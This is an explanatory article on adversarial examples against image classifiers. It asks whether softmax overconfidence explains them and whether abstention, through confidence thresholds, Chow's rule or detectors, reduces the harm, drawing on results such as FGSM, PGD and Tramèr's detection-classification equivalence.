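# Adversarial examples, overconfident classifiers, and whether abstention reduces the harm

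## Adversarial examples, confidence and the option to abstain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a scan, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using labelled examples.

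The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, which classified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet classified the second as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The pattern on its own looks like noise, not a gibbon, and GoogLeNet classified it as a nematode with 8.2% confidence.

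Szegedy and other colleagues had described the phenomenon shortly before. They also found that the same altered image often fools several classifiers with different designs or training data, which makes it hard to dismiss as a quirk of one network.

### Where the confidence comes from

The last layer of a network like GoogLeNet produces one raw score for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into confidences. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

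pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get about 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all three changes nothing. Between two classes, a lead of 0.31 gives the leader 57.7%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. GoogLeNet chooses among far more than two classes, so its scores for the panda will have been different, but the two-class example gives a sense of how modest a shift can separate a hesitant answer from a near-certain one. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the shift to many tiny changes adding up across a large number of pixels.

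The confidences must sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". A classifier whose classes are all animals will label a photograph of a teapot as an animal. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, describes always returning a prediction as a drawback of standard models. Softmax allows low confidence, since ten equal scores would give ten classes 10% each, but in practice the confidence is often high even when no class fits. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. One neural network gave more than 50% to some digit for 98.35% of the samples, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 92.8%.

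Researchers disagree about how far these numbers should be read as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that people often read them this way because they are positive and sum to one, and that some authors object. The usual test is calibration, which requires that about 80% of the answers a classifier gives at 80% confidence are right. But calibration is an average over ordinary inputs, so it may not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker.

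### How an attacker finds the change

Any claim about resistance to attack needs a limit on what the attacker may do, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of distance. For the panda, the distance was the largest change to any single pixel value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same measure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and say that better notions of visual similarity are still needed.

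Within the budget, the attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. Damage here means a high loss, the quantity that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's confidence in the right class falls. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise it. The attack that produced the gibbon, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step in that direction:

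x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class and L the loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, so the attack pushes pixels up or down by the full budget. It requires only one gradient computation. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of .25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still easily read digits altered this much.

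Projected gradient descent is the same idea in many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues tested this attack on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks). They ran it from as many as 100,000 random starting points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

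The same paper used the attack as a defence, called adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images, made afresh as it changes. The usual measure of such a defence is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46%. Robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because it covers only the attacks tried, and it drops when somebody finds a better one.

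Both formulas need the gradient, so they suit white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and its parameters. An attacker without that knowledge can build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target model. Such attacks are weaker, and the same CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against them.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as his knowledge of the network. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in place, and the early history of the field shows why evaluations need such attacks. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened confidences of an earlier one, had apparently cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence, so the 0.5% had reflected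 the weakness of the older attacks.

### Abstaining by threshold

A system can sometimes avoid harm without finding the right answer. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the examples of a diagnostic model that requests further tests when it detects a possible attack, and a self-driving car that makes a controlled stop or hands over to a person when it meets an object it can't identify. Both systems only need to detect that they lack the right answer, which seems easier than finding it.

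Abstention, or rejection, means that the classifier gives no class and passes the input to a fallback. The simplest method is to set a threshold and abstain when the highest softmax confidence falls below it. Other scores can replace the confidence. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) rejects an input when the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the classes, is too high.

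Two quantities describe how such a classifier does on ordinary inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers alone. If a classifier receives 1,000 images, answers 800 and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising the threshold normally lowers both. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* shows how favourable the exchange can be. Its CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv then searched for the threshold that would meet a chosen target, and checked the result on images that they had held back:

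| Target for selective risk | Coverage on held-back images | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Abstaining on about a fifth of the images removed most of the errors. The method also comes with a proof that, with 99.9% probability in these experiments, the selective risk will stay under a stated bound. The proof assumes that future images are drawn at random from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for a camera recording ordinary scenes, but it fails when someone picks images to cause errors.

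Another reason to doubt softmax confidence is that it seems better suited to detecting ambiguous inputs than novel ones. Hendrickx and colleagues treat ambiguity and novelty as separate grounds for rejecting an input, and they list adversarial examples under novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, for instance because two classes overlap, and novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. Low top confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity, since it means that several classes score about equally well. It was a poor sign of novelty for the random noise above, even though noise is extremely unlike the training images.

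Scoring an abstaining classifier under attack takes a new measure, because plain robust accuracy would count a rejected attack as a failure. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, sets two conditions for success on an image x with true class y:

- the classifier answers y on the clean image x;
- on every altered version of x within the budget, it either answers y or rejects.

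The share of images that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with rejection. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would score 100%. Laidlaw and Feizi instead measure two errors separately. Their natural error includes rejections of clean inputs, while their adversarial error counts only attacks that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. They add the two with a weight that depends on how serious a threat attacks pose in the application. Under either scoring method, the attacker must both cause a wrong answer and keep the classifier from abstaining. An experiment whose attacker tries only to cause a wrong answer will tend to overstate how well the defence works.

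### Chow's rule, and the panda

Where should the threshold sit? The classical answer is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, treated recognition as a statistical decision and put weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Suppose the most probable class has probability p. Answering with it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p, while rejecting costs c for certain. Answering is therefore worthwhile when 1 − p is no greater than c, which is to say:

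answer only when p ≥ 1 − c

At the threshold, predicting and rejecting have the same expected penalty. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of that for an error, the threshold is 80%, and the decision is the same whether the true probability of the likelier class is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for two classes. With two classes, c, the penalty for a rejection relative to an error, also has to be below one half for the rule to reject anything, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least 50%.

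People who deploy classifiers often cannot assign a loss to a rejection, especially when rejected inputs go to a person who has other work to do. They may prefer to fix an acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix a coverage and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both of these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning a loss to rejection. The classifier gives the best available answer unless that answer's expected loss exceeds a threshold, in which case it rejects the input. The three formulations differ only in how they set the threshold and how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it.

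All of this assumes, as Chow did, that the true probabilities are fully known, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes is seldom the case in real problems. Chow's rule may not be optimal when a network's softmax confidences are used instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that once the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. Adversarial examples are designed to cause extreme errors of this kind.

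Suppose the rule is applied to the panda example with a rejection penalized a tenth as much as an error, so that c = 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. The rule rejects the clean photograph, which has a confidence of 57.7%, and accepts the doctored one as a gibbon at 99.3%. A classifier that could not abstain would have got the first picture right and the second wrong, for a total penalty of 1. With the option to abstain, the total is 1.1. Changing the threshold cannot get both pictures right, because any threshold low enough to accept the clean photograph also accepts the doctored one. Rejecting the doctored photograph would require c to be below 0.007, which means penalizing an error more than about 140 times as much as a rejection. The classifier would then also reject every ordinary picture on which its confidence was 99.3% or less.

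One pair of pictures is weak evidence, and Goodfellow and colleagues chose this one as a demonstration. The rule may well help on clean images, judging by the CIFAR-10 figures. Goodfellow and colleagues also report a counterexample, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is an older design that responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned template. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. A 90% threshold would have rejected nearly all of the mistakes, along with at least a third of the clean digits. The attack was designed only to cause errors, not to raise the network's confidence in them.

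Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks are "overly confident" at points that do not occur in the data. This suggests letting classifiers abstain, but the diagnosis and the remedy need separate examination. Does overconfidence explain why classifiers fail on adversarial examples, or does it accompany a failure with another cause? Does abstaining reduce the harm when the attacker knows the rule for abstaining and looks for inputs that get past it?

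## Does overconfidence explain adversarial examples?

People who blame adversarial examples on overconfidence may mean any of three things. The first is that overconfidence causes the errors, so a less confident network would make fewer of them. The second is that some property of the network causes both the errors and the high confidence. The third is that the errors have an unrelated cause, but high confidence makes them harmful because it puts them above any threshold for abstaining.

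Lowering a network's confidence should have a different effect under each of these claims. If overconfidence causes adversarial examples, robust accuracy should rise. If it is only a symptom, robust accuracy need not change. If it is the source of the harm, the errors should remain but become easier to reject.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues traced both the errors and the confidence to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Their argument starts from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

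s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With two classes, s is the lead of one class over the other, and softmax turns it into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The most damaging change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel value then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

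ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays fixed as images get larger, but the shift grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With m = 0.05 and a budget ε of 8/255, which is about 3% of the pixel range, the shift is ε × m × n, or about 4.8. That raises a score of −2 to 2.8, and the probability of the wrong class from 12% to 94%. A classifier that fails under this attack can still be very stable under random noise of the same size, because the noise's positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift from noise is ε × m × √n, or about 0.09.

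Overconfidence does not cause the error in this example. The class changes when the score passes zero, and the confidence is high because the same shift moves the score well past zero. If linearity explains adversarial examples, it causes both the errors and the overconfidence.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) replied that the ordinary score is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, the ordinary score grows with n too, so the attacker's shift stays the same size relative to it. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear classifiers that separate handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but making the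 classifier fail on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Changing an image from the black class in the direction of those weights turns its right half grey and then white, so a person would change their answer too.

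The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition that helps to reconcile the two positions. It shows that changing each pixel by 2|s| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) exactly reverses a linear score, so small changes are enough when the score is small relative to the weights. Reaching the boundary takes half that change, which is about 3/255 per pixel value in the CIFAR-10 example above and half the full pixel range in the black-and-white problem. A large number of pixels therefore makes an attack possible but does not guarantee one.

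Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one, though not across all of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its attacked version lie in the same region, as a strict reading of the linear explanation would require. The two lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, but it refutes only the strict version. A network's response can have many small bends and still be roughly straight overall, and an attack that takes a single step along the gradient does work on these networks.

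If linearity produced both the errors and the confidence, the two should rise and fall together across classifiers. The MNIST results of Goodfellow and colleagues, all for the one-step attack with a budget of .25, show only a loose connection:

| Classifier | Attacked digits misclassified | Average confidence in the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Neural network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
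| Neural network after adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The linear classifier misclassified more adversarial examples than the ordinary neural network, but with less confidence. Adversarial training removed four fifths of the network's errors, though the network was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on. Its average confidence on the remaining errors was still above 80%.

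### Confidence far from the training data

The mathematical support for blaming overconfidence mainly concerns inputs that look nothing like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input far enough makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident about it.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The network has a finite number of linear regions, and all of them are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can never return to it. Beyond some point, the line must therefore stay in one region for good. The score of each class k in that region has the form α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The lead of the top class over any other class j is then

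α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

which grows without limit as α grows. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence approaches 100%. If a two-class lead grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v in any region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network.

Far from its training data, an RBF network, by contrast, gives every class nearly the same confidence. Its scores are sums of terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), each centred on a training point xₗ, and far from all the training points every term is close to zero. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit formula for how far is far enough. Such networks are hard to train, however. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, every version that resisted attack had a high error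 rate on its own training data.

The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale an image up indefinitely. It also concerns a different kind of input from the doctored panda, which is almost identical to a real photograph. Hein and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much this difference matters. They trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way. They trained another with added noise images, for which training pushed the confidence towards an even 10% per class. For a third, they first altered the noise images to make the network as confident as possible, and then trained it to have low confidence on those. The average top confidences were:

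| Training | Noise | Attacked noise | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With noise images | 10.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| With attacked noise images | 10.0% | 11.2% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise eliminated overconfidence on noise but did not reduce it on attacked photographs. Training on attacked noise did reduce it somewhat on attacked photographs, which surprised Hein and colleagues because those photographs are still close to real ones. All three networks misclassified 8% to 9% of clean photographs.

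Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, proposed that a network's overconfidence on noise predicts its vulnerability to attack. In their view, modern networks have far more capacity than their training data can constrain, so their behaviour is arbitrary over large areas of the input space. They recommended small networks with strong regularization, which keeps a network simple by, for example, penalizing large weights.

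Researchers tested networks on inputs unlike their training data by altering noise images step by step to raise the confidence in each class. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 100% confidence for every class on images that still looked like noise. A small, strongly regularized network that was also adversarially trained reached only 29% to 54%.

But in the same test, a network that was more confident on noise was also more robust, which counts against the prediction. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the most robust available at the time, also reached 100% confidence on noise in every class. On CIFAR-10, their robust accuracy was 45.8%, compared with about 40% for the small network, which was much less confident on noise and classified only 56% of clean images correctly. The comparison is rough because the networks differed greatly in size.

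Galloway and colleagues' partial answer is that robust accuracy measures resistance only to the attacks tried. They showed that adding the same constant to every pixel, which mostly changes the shade of the background, seriously reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks. Overconfidence on noise may therefore indicate weaknesses that the usual attacks miss, even if it predicts robust accuracy poorly.

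### What perfect uncertainty would achieve

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that, under two conditions, a classifier would have no adversarial examples if its confidence were low on every input for which it had too little evidence. Under their definition, an altered input is an adversarial example only if the model classifies both it and the original with high confidence, and into different classes. Unrecognizable images that the model classifies with high confidence also count, but mistakes made with low confidence do not.

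They state the result for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks whose parameters all fit the training data plausibly. Disagreement among these networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having seen too little data. Gal and Smith measure it as

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

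If one network gives "cat" 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of one bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the epistemic uncertainty is the difference, one bit. If both networks give 50/50, the average and the separate predictions all have an entropy of one bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. In that case the image is ambiguous, and more training data would not help.

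Gal and Smith's conditions are:

- The model classifies its training data perfectly, and its design takes account of every transformation that leaves the class unchanged, such as moving a digit sideways. Each training image then stands in for all its transformed versions.
- Epistemic uncertainty is above a fixed level everywhere except in small balls around those images.

For the proof, suppose there are two classes and 90% counts as high confidence. The model gives each training image a probability of 100% for the right class. Its output is continuous, so the probability stays above 90% within some ball around the image, and no change within the ball alters the class. Outside all the balls, the second condition makes the epistemic uncertainty higher than the entropy of a 90/10 prediction. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the epistemic uncertainty, so the average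 prediction must be more even than 90/10. Every input therefore gets either the right class or a confidence below 90%.

The first condition rules out a trivial solution. Without it, a model could pass by rejecting everything except near-copies of its training images.

Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is "not an 'existence' proof", and the second condition is hard to meet. Uncertainty has to rise at the edge of every ball, in every direction an attacker might choose. A model that met this condition could already detect altered inputs. The theorem also leaves open whether partly meeting it helps, since an attacker could exploit any place where uncertainty doesn't rise. Experiments are needed to show whether real Bayesian neural networks come close.

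Even under ideal conditions, the theorem rules out only confident errors. Outside the balls, the model may still favour the wrong class, with 70% confidence for example, and a classifier that always answers would then be wrong. The result therefore supports the claim that overconfidence makes errors harmful, but gives little support to the claim that overconfidence causes them.

### Errors close to the training data

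Adversarial examples lie close to ordinary inputs, so an explanation has to account for errors near those inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

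"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, and the network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The paper then attacked the network with a version of projected gradient descent that kept each point on its own sphere, so every altered point had the same correct answer as the original and was just as typical of the data. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart.

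A theorem explains why such rare errors can be so near. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator, and so even a small patch of errors is near almost everything.

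The formula does not involve confidence. Two classifiers that misclassify the same points have errors at the same distances, even if one is 51% confident in its wrong answers and the other is 99% confident.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that confidence plays an indirect role. Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network with parameters that classified every point correctly, then trained it in the usual way. Because the usual loss falls as correct answers become more confident, training kept changing the parameters even though there were no errors to fix. The average loss on test data fell further, but after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again. This is probably the closest any of these results comes to showing that overconfidence causes adversarial examples, but even here the cause is a training objective that favours greater confidence on average, regardless of the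 worst case.

Gal and Smith answer the spheres result by pointing to their first condition. A network with rotation built into its design would need only one training point from each sphere, because every other point is a rotation of one of those two, and it would have no adversarial examples. This is a fair reply for spheres, but they also say that it is very difficult to specify all the transformations that leave a photograph's class unchanged.

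The theorem does not transfer directly to real images either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness than that network achieved, and something else must explain why its errors were so close.

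According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Ilyas and co-authors (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise from features that are predictive but not robust. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, a texture too faint for people to notice might appear in 95% of the cat photographs and 5% of the dog photographs. A classifier that detects the texture should give "cat" a confidence of 95%, and it will be right 95% of the time. An attacker can then add the texture to a dog photograph with a tiny change. The classifier fails because the attacker has broken the link between the texture and the animal. Better calibration would not prevent this, because the classifier was already perfectly calibrated on the original data.

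Tanay and Griffin reach a similar conclusion from geometry. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction with little variation without losing accuracy on ordinary images, and the tilt can bring the boundary very close to all of them. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularization limited the tilt. Both explanations concern what the classifier has learned to respond to and where it puts its boundary, and neither requires the classifier to be overconfident.

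### Lowering the confidence on its own

The most direct test of overconfidence as a cause is to lower a network's confidence and change nothing else. Temperature scaling, a common repair for poor calibration, does exactly this. It divides every score by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T))

Here n is the number of classes. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back ordinary data. For an overconfident network, T is above 1. Ordinary softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 67%, 24% and 9%, while softmax with T = 2 turns them into about 51%, 31% and 19%. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so every image keeps its predicted class. Every adversarial example therefore still works, and robust accuracy without abstention stays the same however good the calibration becomes.

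Temperature scaling does not help much with abstention either. With two classes, confidence depends only on the top class's lead in score over the other, and scaling keeps the leads of different images in the same order, so any threshold applied after scaling rejects the same images as some other threshold applied before it. If the panda example had only two classes, setting T = 5 would take the clean photograph from 57.7% to about 52% and the doctored one from 99.3% to 73%. A 90% threshold would reject both, but the doctored photograph would still have the higher confidence. With more classes, scaling can change the order of some images, so the equivalence is only approximate. Galloway and colleagues compare temperature scaling to defensive distillation, which also softened a network's confidences and left it open to attack.

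A large study seems at first to point the other way. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public robustness leaderboard, with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. It measured overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

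The study's calibration figures are harder to interpret. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the usual definition, under which a network that is overconfident throughout cannot have a calibration error above its error rate. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks misclassify far fewer than 67% of clean images. The paper also reports that adversarial training does not always improve calibration on clean data. The study's comparison of overconfidence is safer to rely on.

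The researchers compared two kinds of training, and both robustness and confidence differed between them. This is good evidence that adversarial training lowers overconfidence, although some of the robust networks also trained on extra data that their counterparts did not get. A likely reason is that attacked training images are hard to classify, and confident mistakes on them are penalized heavily during training. But the study cannot show that lower confidence produces robustness, because the researchers did not lower confidence separately.

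Two designs in the study come closer to such a test. One normalizes the network's internal features and the other combines three networks. Both had much lower confidence than the rest, with or without adversarial training, but the versions with ordinary training were still not robust. Low confidence was evidently not enough to make them robust, which agrees with the argument from temperature scaling.

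### Confidence and harm

For a classifier that must always answer, an error does the same damage at 51% confidence as at 99%. Confidence matters once a threshold or a person uses it to decide whether to act on the answer. The experiment by Hein and colleagues gives an idea of how much could be gained. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images and measured how many attacked images it also accepted:

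| Data set | Ordinary training | Training with attacked noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 100% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 100% | 97.5% |

With ordinary training, the confidence threshold was almost useless. Training the classifier to be less confident on adversarially perturbed noise made the threshold useful for house numbers, moderately useful on CIFAR-10 and close to useless on a data set with a hundred classes. So overconfidence explains some of the harm, at least against this attack, but the benefit of reducing it varies too much between data sets to rely on.

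How well confidence separates correct answers from errors also depends on the attack. Grabinski and colleagues found that the confidence of adversarially trained networks could separate correct answers on clean images from errors under a projected gradient descent attack, whereas the confidence of ordinary networks failed completely. Under Squares, an attack that makes random changes without using the gradient, ordinary networks did almost as well as adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training fits the attacks used in training too closely.

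A further reason may be that Squares changes an image only until the label flips, which tends to leave the image just across the boundary, where confidence is low. In the linear example with 3,072 pixel values, an attacker who stopped there would change each value by a little over 3/255 and get a confidence just above 50%, which almost any threshold would reject. Using the full budget of 8/255 would raise the confidence to 94%.

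## Why rejecting doctored inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, or when it finds statistical traces of tampering in the image or in the network's internal features. Tramèr proved that detecting attacked images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, whatever the classifier looks for, although researchers have largely considered it easier. If a model withstands changes up to ε by rejecting some inputs, anyone can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 without rejecting any. The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, but building it takes no additional training data.

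### From rejecting to classifying

Call the model that may reject a detector. It succeeds on an image if it answers correctly when the image is clean, and either answers correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. The theorem builds a classifier out of the detector, which handles any input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it answers, give the same answer.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector answers, and give that answer.
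3. If there is no such input, guess a class at random.

Suppose the detector succeeds on an image x with true class y, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If the detector labels z, the label must be y, because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector does not reject. It always finds one, because x itself qualifies. Any input w that it finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x and the detector must label it y. The classifier therefore outputs y in both cases.

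This holds for every image on which the detector succeeds, so a detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is 80% at ε gives a classifier whose robust accuracy is at least 80% at ε/2. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

To illustrate the halving, suppose the inputs are points on a line, with a clean point of class A at 0 and a clean point of class B at 10. The detector answers A within 1 of 0, answers B within 1 of 10, and rejects everything else. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 9 to get a wrong answer, so the detector withstands every shift below 9.

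Now take ε = 8.8, which makes the search distance 4.4. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 4.4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches from 0 to 8.8. That range includes points the detector labels A but none it labels B, since those begin at 9, so the classifier answers A. The same reasoning works for any shift below 4.5. When the shift and the search distance are both 4.5, the search covers 0 to 9 and finds both labels. A classifier that chose the nearer clean point would withstand shifts up to 5, but it would need the locations of the clean points, while the construction only needs access to the detector.

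### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over noisy lines have long known a similar relation between detecting errors and correcting them. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can tell, because the result is not a valid message. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works for one flipped bit, since 010 is nearer to 000 than to 111. But it fails for two, since 000 might arrive as 011, which is nearer to 111.

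In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. Detection requires only that noise never turns one valid message into another, while correction requires each damaged message to stay closer to its original than to any other valid message. Tramèr treats a clean image as a valid message and an attacked image as a damaged one. The search in step 2 corresponds to the receiver choosing the nearest valid message, with inputs that the detector answers taking the place of valid messages.

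### From classifying to rejecting

The theorem also has a converse. One can turn a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 into a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input z, then searches everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the classifier puts in a different class. If it finds one, it rejects z; otherwise it gives the classifier's answer.

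The detector answers when the classifier assigns the same class to every input within ε/2 of the one it receives, and rejects it otherwise. Take an image x of class y for which the classifier assigns y to every input within ε/2. The detector then answers y on x. Suppose an attacker could move x by at most ε to a point z where the detector gives a wrong answer. The classifier would have to assign that wrong class to every input within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always assigns y, so no such z can exist.

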